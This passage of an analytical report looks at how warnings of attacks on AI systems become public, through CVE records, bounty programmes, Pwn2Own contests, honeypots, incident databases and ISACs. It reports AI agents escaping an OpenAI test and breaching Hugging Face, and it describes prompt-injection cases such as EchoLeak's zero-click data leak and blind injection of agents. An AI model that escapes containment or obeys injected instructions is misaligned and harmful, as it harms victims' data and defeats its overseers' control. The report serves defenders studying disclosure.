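The reservation date is less informative than it looks, because vendors can reserve numbers in batches before they know which flaws will get them. The date of the final fix is also uncertain. Information Security Buzz puts it in May, but Microsoft was still finding related problems that month.

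The CVE record appeared less than an hour and a half after Goldman's article, but 131 to 161 days after Aim's private report, depending on which day in January Aim sent it. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the problem's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

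The case for delaying disclosure was that customers could not have repaired a service that Microsoft ran on its own computers, and an early announcement would have shown attackers where to look. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers for customers, points out that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore emails from outside. With an earlier warning, cautious ones could have done so in January. Companies that built similar assistants also lost five months in which they could have checked their own products.

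Microsoft says the EchoLeak flaw affected no customers, but outsiders can't easily check this because Microsoft holds the relevant logs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation, but it made that judgement three days after publication. EchoLeak counts as "demonstrated" on MITRE's scale and has no measurable lead time.

Several outlets covered the story but did not independently confirm it. For instance, heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* relies on Aim, Microsoft and the Fortune article by Goldman. A later academic case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, calls the exploit the first "real-world" one of its kind. The term is accurate only in that the product was real, since nobody has reported a criminal using the exploit.

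Aim also had a commercial interest, since it says on its page that existing public safeguards do not stop this kind of attack and then recommends its own. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, but Aim's interest is a reason to be careful with its wider claims. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described the attack as an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Aim called it a "first" on the narrower grounds that it needed no particular action by the user and put no limits on which data could leak, so the two descriptions can both be correct. A reader who had followed the earlier cases would have known about the general danger well before June 2025, though not about this flaw.

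### What a CVE record contains

Microsoft itself wrote the CVE record for EchoLeak, so the record alone is not an independent assessment. CISA and the US National Vulnerability Database then added their own assessments.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the database scored it 7.5, or "high". Microsoft assumed that an attack could reach beyond the flawed component and alter some data, whereas the database counted only the loss of confidential information. The case is an exception to researchers' frequent complaint that vendors play down their findings.

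The record is of little use to customers. It lists the affected version of Copilot as a hyphen, because customers of an online service have no version to look up. They also had no update to install. Microsoft published the advisory only for transparency, as heise online explains. More than a year later, long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, an automated forecast shown with the record still put the chance of someone exploiting it within 30 days at about 7%, higher than the forecast for 94% of other vulnerabilities.

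The record is also hard to find by type of attack. Its summary uses the term "AI command injection", and its category covers all injection flaws, including those in ordinary software. A search of the text of CVE records for "prompt injection" would miss one of the best-known examples. It's safer to search for the names of the products an organisation uses.

### Which flaws vendors accept

Vendors' rules about which reports they will consider affect which flaws reach the public through coordinated disclosure. In the fullest study of these rules, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, which they took from lists by the market research firm Gartner.

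| Way to report a flaw | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty programme that pays | 40% |
| Disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Contact address or similar channel only | 8% |
| None found | 36% |

Only 8% of companies that provide generative models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these platforms harder to reach and attack. But someone who does find a flaw in one will often not know whom to tell.

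Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The next table covers the policies that named a particular attack.

| Attack | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

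The percentages leave out every vendor whose policy doesn't name the attack, so they are easy to misread. The 90% for model extraction represents nine companies, about 3% of the whole sample. The numbers are so small that one more policy for or against adversarial examples would noticeably change the percentage for that attack.

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of a flaw when their policies described it by its result. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. A researcher who can use prompt injection to read another customer's files may therefore do better to report the flaw as unauthorised data access than as prompt injection.

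Vendors that exclude jailbreaks usually argue that they do little harm or that nobody can fix them. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI has said that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Anthropic, by contrast, has expanded its bounty programme to improve its safeguards. When a vendor excludes jailbreaks, a person who finds one has no prospect of payment and no agreed embargo, and so is more tempted to post it at once.

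A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors, or 44%, in a "silent" group that takes reports but doesn't address AI in its rules. One of them, the AI coding tool maker Cursor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code on a user's computer. A researcher can't know in advance whether such a company will welcome a report.

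Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered some form of safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Only 18% of the other policies did. Without that promise, researchers may decide it is safer not to warn anyone about what they find.

### How far policies lag behind

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and with papers from the four leading security conferences. They concluded that vendors began addressing AI flaws later than academics did, and after real-world incidents had occurred. By 2006, academics were asking whether machine learning could be secure, and public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012. The first policy to mention AI appeared in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty programme.

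Researchers published the first academic model extraction attack in 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to say that they accepted reports of such attacks. Seven companies updated their rules on AI flaws that year, and at least 20 did in 2024.

These dates show when vendors changed their wording, which may not be when they started to accept reports. A company could have fixed AI flaws for years under a general policy or through a private programme. Piao and colleagues call this part of their study less precise than the rest. Still, anyone who waited for a vendor's policy to name an attack would have learned of it late.

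The types of problem in the incidents also differed from those in vendors' policies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Some policies gave much attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

Most incidents reach the database through news reports and public submissions, and people notice an offensive chatbot more readily than a stolen model. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what gets into the news than of which attacks are most common, and it does not show that vendors worry about the wrong attacks.

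### Bounty platforms and Pwn2Own

Many vendors run their programmes through bounty platforms, companies that receive reports and handle payments. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd for security flaws and a separate form for harmful content. Mozilla's 0DIN takes reports about any developer's AI systems. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added categories for language model flaws to their reporting forms, so researchers can label a report as an AI flaw even if the vendor's policy doesn't say whether it accepts such reports.

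Piao and colleagues found public reward information for AI flaws in 33 bug bounty programmes. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more for most AI flaws, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for other flaws.

Bounty programmes rarely show outsiders the reports they receive, but contests are more open. The security company TrendAI runs one, Pwn2Own, through its Zero Day Initiative. Teams attack current versions of well-known products on stage and under a time limit. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that teams at the May 2026 contest in Berlin demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws and won $1,298,250. For the first time, the targets included AI coding agents, which write and run code for a user.

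OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) lists 36 successful attacks, 23 of them against AI products or their supporting software.

| Kind of product | Successful attacks in Berlin |
|---|---|
| Coding agents | OpenAI Codex 4, Claude Code 3, Cursor 2 |
| Software for running models or connecting to them | LiteLLM 3, LM Studio 2, Ollama 1 |
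| NVIDIA software | Megatron Bridge 4, Container Toolkit 2 |
| Other | Chroma (a database) 1, Claude Desktop 1 |

On the first day, three of the 11 successful AI entries used flaws that somebody already knew about. In two of the three cases, against Codex and Claude Code, the vendor itself had known. The attacks still worked on stage, so the vendors had evidently not finished fixing these flaws, which had not been made public. Repeat discoveries like these also suggest that attackers could find the same flaws during an embargo.

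Most of the flaws that Childs names from that first day were ordinary programming errors, such as a failure to restrict which files a program may open. The results provide little evidence about adversarial examples or poisoning. They are more relevant to indirect prompt injection, because entries against coding agents had to start from something an attacker controls, such as a web page or code repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) quotes this rule.

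The latest contest took place in Cork, Ireland, from 6 to 8 October 2026. Contestants found 98 flaws and won $1,262,000, according to Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*, but these totals also cover phones, printers and smart home devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) reports that on the first day, one team broke into Codex with a single flaw and another combined five to break into Oracle's Autonomous AI Database. An earlier attempt on the same database, in Berlin, ran out of time.

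A successful entry is strong evidence that an attack works, because the organisers watch it and confirm the flaw before passing it to the vendor. KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own* stresses that this doesn't show that criminals are using the attack. A product missing from the list of successes isn't necessarily safer, since perhaps nobody tried to attack it.

The warning reaches the public in two parts. On the day of the contest, anyone can read which product failed and often what type of flaw caused it. Vendors then have 90 days to release a fix before the organisers publish the details. For flaws shown on the last day in Berlin, that period ended on 14 August. An operator can use the first announcement to restrict what a coding agent may access, without waiting for the details.

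TrendAI (2026) says its paying customers receive protection an average of three months before the rest of the industry. After Cork, the company put the figure at 115 days. It also says vendors increasingly leave reported flaws unfixed, but the announcement gives no numbers for this. The claim may be true, but it also gives people a reason to buy TrendAI's product.

### The growing load on triage

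AI tools make it easier to search for flaws and to write about them. In a few minutes, a language model can produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a vendor's employee may need hours to show that the report is false. Some vendors have started to set rules, and Piao and colleagues found two whose policies addressed the use of AI in testing or report-writing, including a requirement that researchers disclose it.

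Google counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These counts cover all kinds of software and exclude reports that vendors rejected, so they show that vendors have more real flaws to deal with but don't measure how much time vendors lose on worthless reports.

Some of the flaws that AI finds are serious. Half of those that Google thought AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. But according to separate research that the magazine mentions, attackers have used only 1% of AI-discovered flaws. Potential severity is therefore a poor guide to which of these flaws need attention first.

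A longer queue of reports delays the public warning, because the embargo usually lasts until the vendor has a fix. The longer queue also makes a busy team more likely to dismiss a valid report. Researchers complained of slow replies and disputes over severity even before the recent rise in reports.

### Government testers

Government institutes also test AI systems and report flaws to the developers before the flaws become public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in the United Kingdom.

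In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* announced that the two institutes had helped identify security issues in the companies' advanced systems. OpenAI and Anthropic described the resulting improvements in their own blog posts. The announcement doesn't name any flaw or give the date of any report, so readers cannot tell from it how long the public waited to learn of the flaws.

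The arrangement helps the developers' customers, who get a repaired system, more than it helps other operators. Government testers can bring expertise that few freelancers have, and they aren't trying to sell a security product. But they work in partnership with the companies they test, and in this case the companies published the details, so anyone following this source has to read the developers' posts as well as the institutes' announcements.

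### Flaws that fit no CVE record

EchoLeak fitted the CVE system because it was one flaw in one product from one vendor. Other attacks, such as jailbreaks, fit less well because they may affect models from several developers, work only some of the time, and be impossible to fix with a single product update.

Such attacks also take a lot of work to report. Piao and colleagues cite research by Boucher and Anderson, who told the makers of several commercial language-processing systems about an attack that used invisible changes to text. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time.

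Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS had 53. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures, asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. This matters for triage because a vendor has much less time once attackers can read about a flaw.

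The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Anyone who finds a flaw shared by several companies' models therefore has to contact each company separately and fill in a different form for each. If they stop after the first report, the other companies get no warning.

Their proposed remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting security vulnerabilities, harmful behaviour and past incidents. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

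For other flaws, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can use up to 30. The system then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can keep or send to several developers, government agencies and public databases at once. The design works with CVE records but doesn't depend on them.

Longpre and colleagues developed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had already found, and the team changed the form in response to their comments. This shows that people can use the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

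Sharing a report of an unrepaired flaw with more recipients also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing no reports by default and letting the reporter choose who receives them. But it cannot make the recipients agree on an embargo. If one company repairs its model in a week and another takes five months, somebody still has to decide when to tell the public.

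## Reports of attacks already in use

An embargo binds researchers and vendors, but an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it at once. The public learns of such an attack only after someone notices it, usually an AI developer reading the logs of its own services, a security firm running decoy systems, a researcher scanning public collections of models, or a victim investigating what went wrong.

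### Developers' account and query logs

A company that offers a model online can record who sends each query and what the model answers. Automated filters flag suspicious accounts, and investigators review the activity and decide whether to ban the user. Guru and colleagues studied 832 account holders whom Anthropic had banned in this way. They summarised what each one had done and matched the summaries to techniques in ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations.

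Query logs can contain an attacker's exact requests, and they are the best place to catch model extraction. But a developer sees only the parts of an attack that use its model. Only 54 of the 832 account holders used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and some techniques common in real break-ins, such as tampering with cloud services, were rare in the data. Attackers may do this work by hand or with another company's model. If they run an open model on their own computer, its developer has no log.

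The study also can't show how common each technique is among attackers, because Guru and colleagues included only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The share of account holders they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they concede that better detection may have contributed.

The study came out on 3 June 2026 and covers accounts that Anthropic banned from March 2025 onwards, so the oldest cases were about 15 months old when it was published. Anthropic says it shares technical details with partners in government and industry all the time, so some organisations probably heard about the cases much earlier than the public.

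### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract attackers. Its operator puts a server on the open internet, often with fake passwords on it, and records every request. The server has no legitimate users, so almost any contact is worth investigating. A decoy can imitate a product or run the actual software. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* describes decoys that ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents by dragging blocks on a screen. One attacker apparently wanted the passwords and keys stored on the server.

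Honeypots record what attackers do without relying on victims to report attacks, but they mostly catch people who search the internet for exposed servers. A typical honeypot has no employee whose assistant reads a malicious email, so it would miss an attack like EchoLeak. It also has no training data that anyone would want to poison. The absence of such attacks from honeypot reports is therefore only weak evidence that criminals don't use them.

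The headline numbers in these reports can be misleading. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counts 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that posed as Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Two internet addresses produced 88% of them in eleven days. These addresses mostly sent harmless messages, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, apparently to see which models would answer. GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets, because both addresses had long records of exploiting other flaws.

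GreyNoise saw a second campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, that tried to make the decoys connect to an outside server. It judged that the senders were probably security researchers or bounty hunters. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports similar probes on its own Ollama decoys but describes the senders as attackers mapping vulnerable systems. Because the two firms used separate sensors, their reports are good evidence that the probing happened, but they don't establish who was doing it or why.

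Counting addresses is also a poor way to count attackers. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the cloud security firm Sysdig, reports attacks on Langflow decoys from six addresses within 48 hours. Four of the addresses sent identical code within 35 minutes, and Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they may also have shared an operator, which would make two operators in total.

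A honeypot may miss an attack and record only its effects. The cloud security firm Wiz ran decoys of several AI products, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports "blind" prompt injection against software for building agents. The attacker tells the agent to contact an internet address that the attacker controls. The agent's reply may reveal nothing, but if a signal arrives at that address, the attacker knows the agent obeyed. Successful attackers then used the server to mine cryptocurrency.

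Wiz recorded the commands that ran but not the prompts, so the prompt in its report is a reconstruction based on those commands and on published attack guides. An ordinary flaw that lets outsiders run commands could leave much the same traces. The report is therefore strong evidence that attackers took over AI servers to mine cryptocurrency, but weaker evidence that they used prompt injection to do it.

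### From advisory to first attack

Honeypots are the main source of measurements of how soon attackers use a flaw after it is published. The table shows four cases from spring 2026. The LiteLLM figure comes from the Zenity report, and the others come from the Langflow report and two more Sysdig reports, *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) and *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Software | What it does | Flaw made public | First attempt on a decoy | Gap |
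|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds AI agents | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 19 h 59 min |
| Marimo | Runs notebooks for data analysis | 8 April, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 h 41 min |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests on to many providers' models | 10 April | By 15 April | Up to 5 days |
| LMDeploy | Runs language and image models | 21 April, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 h 31 min |

Sysdig found no public attack code for Langflow, Marimo or LMDeploy at the time of the first attempt on each. The attackers worked from the advisories, which named the vulnerable part of the program and the missing check. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server could make it run Python code with a single request and no password. Marimo gave any visitor a command line. The attacker copied the fake cloud keys from the Marimo decoy within 15 minutes of first connecting to it.

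These gaps are upper limits, because Sysdig set up its decoys only after each advisory had appeared. If someone attacked a real server in the first few hours, the firm would not have seen it.

The choice of starting point matters even more. LMDeploy's developers published an advisory on their project's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at 15:09 on 18 April. Sysdig counted from three days later, when the notice reached GitHub's main advisory page, because individual projects' notices are hard to search. The gap is more than 84 hours if counted from the first notice, and about 30 hours if counted from the flaw's appearance in the US National Vulnerability Database on 20 April. An operator who followed LMDeploy's own page would have had three and a half days to react.

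The flaw in Marimo still had no CVE number when Sysdig reported the attack, so defenders relying on CVE numbers would have learned of it later. According to Wiz, attackers often start even earlier with open-source AI software, as soon as the fix appears in the public code.

The four cases are not a random sample, since firms are more likely to write about flaws that attackers began using almost immediately. CyberScoop reports that, across all kinds of software, the average time from publication of a CVE record to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. It takes the figures from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which also found that attackers were already using 23.43% of the flaws by the time the record came out. These figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

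Sysdig cites a very different figure published by the Zero Day Clock project, which puts the median time to exploitation at hours in 2024, down from 771 days in 2018. Attackers can't have slowed from hours to months over the next two years, so the two projects must be measuring different things. Neither figure is a good prediction of how soon attackers will exploit a flaw in a particular AI tool. The honeypot cases show that attackers can be using a flaw within half a day, even in a product with few users. Marimo and LMDeploy are both much less popular than Langflow.

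### AI products in CISA's list

The US agency CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue after finding evidence that attackers have used it. The catalogue is stricter than a general database of flaws, and AI products now appear in it regularly.

CISA added its first Langflow flaw to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in May 2025. It added the Langflow flaw in the table about ten months later. Paganini (2026) reported that addition in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* on 26 March, eight days after the first attempt on Sysdig's decoys. CISA added a LiteLLM flaw in June. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber security team, recorded two more Langflow entries, one in July in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and one in August in *CISA Adds Actively Exploited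 Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Attackers may already be using a flaw that is not in the catalogue, so a flaw's absence is weaker evidence than its presence. When Sysdig published its reports on Marimo and LMDeploy, neither product was in the catalogue, although attackers had already tried both flaws on decoys. The repeated entries for Langflow are more useful as a warning about the product. An operator who saw the first one in 2025 had good reason to take Langflow off the public internet before the next three appeared.

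### Scans of model repositories

A scanner can download models from a public repository and check them for malicious code. It can find a malicious file before anyone falls victim to it, but it usually can't detect whether anyone has. It also misses backdoors trained into a model, because these contain no suspicious code.

Firms often publish indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that other defenders can search for. One common indicator is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes of the four Hugging Face files that ReversingLabs found. An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, so an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single byte. The review discusses "fuzzy" hashes, which also match similar files, but doesn't test them on models.

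Internet addresses can be even weaker evidence. In another case in the review, researchers examined nine malicious models from a single Hugging Face user and looked up four related addresses in a threat database. Two had no recorded attacks, and the latest attacks from the other two were in 2019 and 2022. One address belonged to an education and research network in Sri Lanka and another to a research institute in South Korea, so it is hard to tell whether a criminal or a researcher made the models.

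### What victims find and when they tell

An organisation that investigates its own break-in can learn things that a honeypot can't show, such as how the attackers reached a real system and what they took. But the investigation depends on the traces they left. In one attack Wiz recorded, the attacker installed mining software through LiteLLM, then deleted the files while the program kept running in memory. The connection test the attacker had misused still reported success, and someone who examined only the server's disk afterwards would have found little.

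Many victims keep what they find to themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the documents that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. These filings are therefore a poor source of early warnings, but the low figure doesn't prove that companies hid the rest, because the rules require them to disclose only what matters to investors, and most of the incidents were not attacks. In November 2026, a US government task force discussed how to get operators of critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA.

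A full account of an attack can take weeks to appear, even when the victim discloses it quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI breached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Technical reports by OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, came out on 26 August, according to Fortune.

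The first public notice came five days after the attack began, and the detailed explanation took another 41 days. OpenAI ran the agents but connected them with the attack only after the victim had gone public. CNA writes that OpenAI and other AI companies later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

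### How much of a threat report is about attacks on AI

Readers who want to know about attacks on machine learning systems will find very different amounts of material in these reports.

| Report | What it covers | Part about attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | None |
| VulnCheck | 495 exploited flaws in all kinds of software | Almost 6% |
| Zenity | Three groups of findings from decoys | One group fully, two in part |
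| Wiz | Three patterns of attack on decoys | All |

Guru and colleagues studied only how attackers use AI. Their most serious case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers used Claude for much of the work of breaking into government and infrastructure targets. Some account holders may have had to jailbreak Claude first, but the study doesn't count such cases separately.

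The 6% in the table comes from CyberScoop's summary and amounts to fewer than 30 flaws. VulnCheck says they affect tools for building models, platforms that spread work over many computers, gateways, agents and workflow automation. These flaws are in the software around a model, and the same is true of nearly everything in the Wiz report except the suspected prompt injection.

Zenity's report is the hardest to classify. One intruder used a decoy's model to power Strix, a hacking agent, and sent it against a French online shop with orders to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The intruder attacked an AI system by using the decoy without authorization, and also used AI to attack the shop. Someone compiling statistics on "AI attacks" could include this case under either heading, or count it twice.

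Security firms also tend to suggest that attackers use AI, even when the evidence is thin. Sysdig treats the speed of the Marimo attack as a sign that attackers are using AI to write their code. But according to its own log, the attacker paused for six minutes between sessions and mistyped a command, and Sysdig itself judged that this person was exploring the server by hand. AI may still have helped write the code, but nothing in the log shows that it did. Sysdig, Aim, TrendAI, Wiz and Zenity all have products to sell.

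### Public databases of flaws and incidents

Two databases try to collect cases from everywhere. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes contributions from volunteers. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. They also found ten reports of specific cases, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. There were no entries from 2024, so a reader who relied on AVID that year would have seen nothing new.

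AVID also covers bias and poor performance, so not every entry is about an attack. One of the two reports from 2025 is about a model that rated neutral sentences about films differently depending on the country they mentioned. Someone had already pointed this out on Twitter in March 2022. Krawczyk and colleagues call AVID promising but short of contributors.

The AI Incident Database is much larger. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports, or about four per incident. Nearly every entry gives a title, a description, an approximate date and the organisations involved. Optional fields cover the type of harm, the sector, the stage at which the system failed and the attacker's intent, but contributors fill them in unevenly. Readers who want to separate attacks from accidents need the intent field, but often have to read the descriptions instead.

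Even the database's basic fields can be misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues mention an incident in which hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, and the database lists the hackers as "deployers" of the system alongside the company. Their comparison, which also drew on two other databases, covered 1,901 incidents. For 865 of these, the researchers found no date for the start of the harm and had to use the date under which the database listed the incident, so nobody can calculate a reliable lead time from those records.

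Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that these databases depend on media coverage. They miss incidents that nobody reported and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. A low count for a type of attack therefore doesn't mean that the attack is rare.

### Waiting for proof of use

Reports of attacks already in use are the clearest evidence that an attack matters outside the laboratory. They remove the main doubt about a preprint or a contest demonstration, which is whether any criminal would bother to use the attack. An attack on a decoy comes from a real attacker, but it is slightly weaker evidence than a break-in at a real company. A report can't help the first victims, because it results from the attack on them.

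Everyone else can still benefit from a report of an attack, as the Langflow case shows. The first attacks came 20 hours after the advisory, Sysdig's report after two days, and CISA's listing after nine. Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a fix at about 20 days. An organisation that installed the fix on the day of CISA's listing would therefore have been faster than usual, but its server would have been open to attack for more than a week.

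VulnCheck's figures suggest that attackers use roughly 1.3% of all flaws, so treating every advisory as an emergency would mean about 75 emergency repairs for each one that was needed. The rate is probably much higher for flaws like those in Langflow and Marimo, which anyone on the internet could exploit without a password. For such tools, it makes sense to cut off public access as soon as the advisory appears, since this is quick and easy to reverse. Steps that take more work, such as replacing the tool, can wait until attacks are reported.

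This approach fails for attacks that neither a decoy nor a log would reveal. A company that downloads a model with a backdoor trained into it may never find out, and so would not report the attack. Research results may be the only warning of such attacks.

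## Sector information-sharing centres and closed groups

Organisations that would never announce an attack publicly may still describe it to others in their sector. Much of this sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which are membership bodies for sectors such as banking, health care and water. FS-ISAC, the centre for financial services, has existed since 1999. AI developers have a smaller group of their own, and the US government runs several schemes that connect companies with its agencies. Members can learn of an attack before the public does, but outsiders see little of what these groups share.

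### How an ISAC handles a report

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise referral letters, and hidden text in one letter makes the assistant send patient data to an outsider. Procedures differ between centres, but the hospital's report would usually go through these steps:

1. The hospital tells its ISAC what happened and how far the information may travel.
2. The hospital or the ISAC's staff remove anything that would identify the hospital or its patients.
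3. Analysts check the report. They may ask for the letter itself, compare the case with other members' reports and look for public accounts of the same technique.
4. The analysts give the alert a Traffic Light Protocol label, which tells recipients how far they may pass it on.
5. The ISAC sends the alert to its members, often with indicators of compromise and advice.
6. Sometimes the ISAC later publishes a version for everyone, usually with less detail.

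An international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, maintains the labels. There are five:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people to whom the source gives it directly |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The wider community, such as other firms in the sector, but not the public |
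| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are a convention, and a member who ignores them risks losing the other members' trust. The labels can also keep a warning from someone who needs it. If the alert about the letter is amber, a second hospital should not forward it to the company that makes the assistant, because a supplier is not a client. The company may then not learn of the flaw unless the first hospital reports it separately.

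Removing identifying detail also makes an alert less useful. To judge whether the attack is relevant to them, other hospitals need to know which assistant was attacked, which version it was, and what it had permission to do. If only one hospital in the region uses that product, those details identify the victim. Leaving them out protects that hospital, but readers then learn little more than that prompt injection exists.

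The case would count as "realized" on MITRE's scale, so it would be stronger evidence than most preprints. But analysts usually can't repeat the attack on the victim's own system, and they can't estimate a success rate from a single incident.

### Why companies share in private

A public report of the attack would also reach people who might copy it. It could bring lawsuits, questions from regulators and complaints from patients, while most of the benefit would go to other hospitals. An ISAC gives a hospital more reason to report, because it limits the audience and each member receives the others' reports in return.

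The arrangement leaves out non-members. A small clinic without security staff may run the same assistant as a large hospital and never see the alert. Some of the information becomes public later, for example when ISAC members contribute to MITRE ATLAS.

### Speed and accuracy

No one has published a measurement of how quickly ISACs warn their members about attacks on AI systems, or of how often those warnings are wrong. Researchers could date preprints and CVE records because anyone can look them up, but most ISAC alerts carry labels that forbid publication, so an outsider can't assemble a sample.

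Private alerts also distort measurements of how quickly other sources report attacks. Suppose an ISAC warns its members on 1 March, a researcher publishes the same attack on 31 March and a catalogue lists it on 30 April. An outsider would calculate a reporting lag of 30 days for the catalogue, but the true lag is 60 days because the ISAC's warning was the first report.

Members can check whether a centre gives early warning by recording when each alert arrives and comparing that date with the first public report. If most alerts arrive after the public report, the centre is mainly filtering public news, which can save a busy security team a lot of reading but isn't early warning. Some attacks also start too soon for any filter to help. An ISAC that took a full day to check and forward the Langflow advisory would have been too late for the first attack.

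Even members find it hard to judge whether a report is accurate. ISACs exchange information with government agencies and, through the National Council of ISACs, with one another. A bank could therefore receive three warnings about a single incident: an alert from its own centre, another from a different sector's centre and a government notice. With the victim's name removed, the bank may be unable to tell that all three come from the same original report. Circular reporting is easier to spot in research papers because they have reference lists.

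Opinions about sharing are easier to find than measurements of it. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI tools. This is only indirect evidence about warnings of attacks on AI.

### General guidance and specific warnings

The material ISACs publish for everyone tends to be general guidance, which describes types of attack and recommends ways to prepare for them. A warning of a specific new attack, by contrast, names the affected product, describes what the attacker did and gives the reader something to check today.

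In February 2024, FS-ISAC published a set of papers on AI, one of which covered types of attack on AI systems and frameworks for controlling them. Others dealt with choosing AI suppliers and rules for employees who use outside AI services. A bank without an AI policy could learn a good deal from the papers, but they were not early warnings, because researchers had described the main types of attack years before.

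IT-ISAC, whose members come from the information technology industry, says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it frequently shares AI-related threat intelligence with members and has dedicated forums for the subject. The post gives no examples and mostly discusses attackers who use AI, so it is unclear how much of this intelligence concerns attacks on AI systems.

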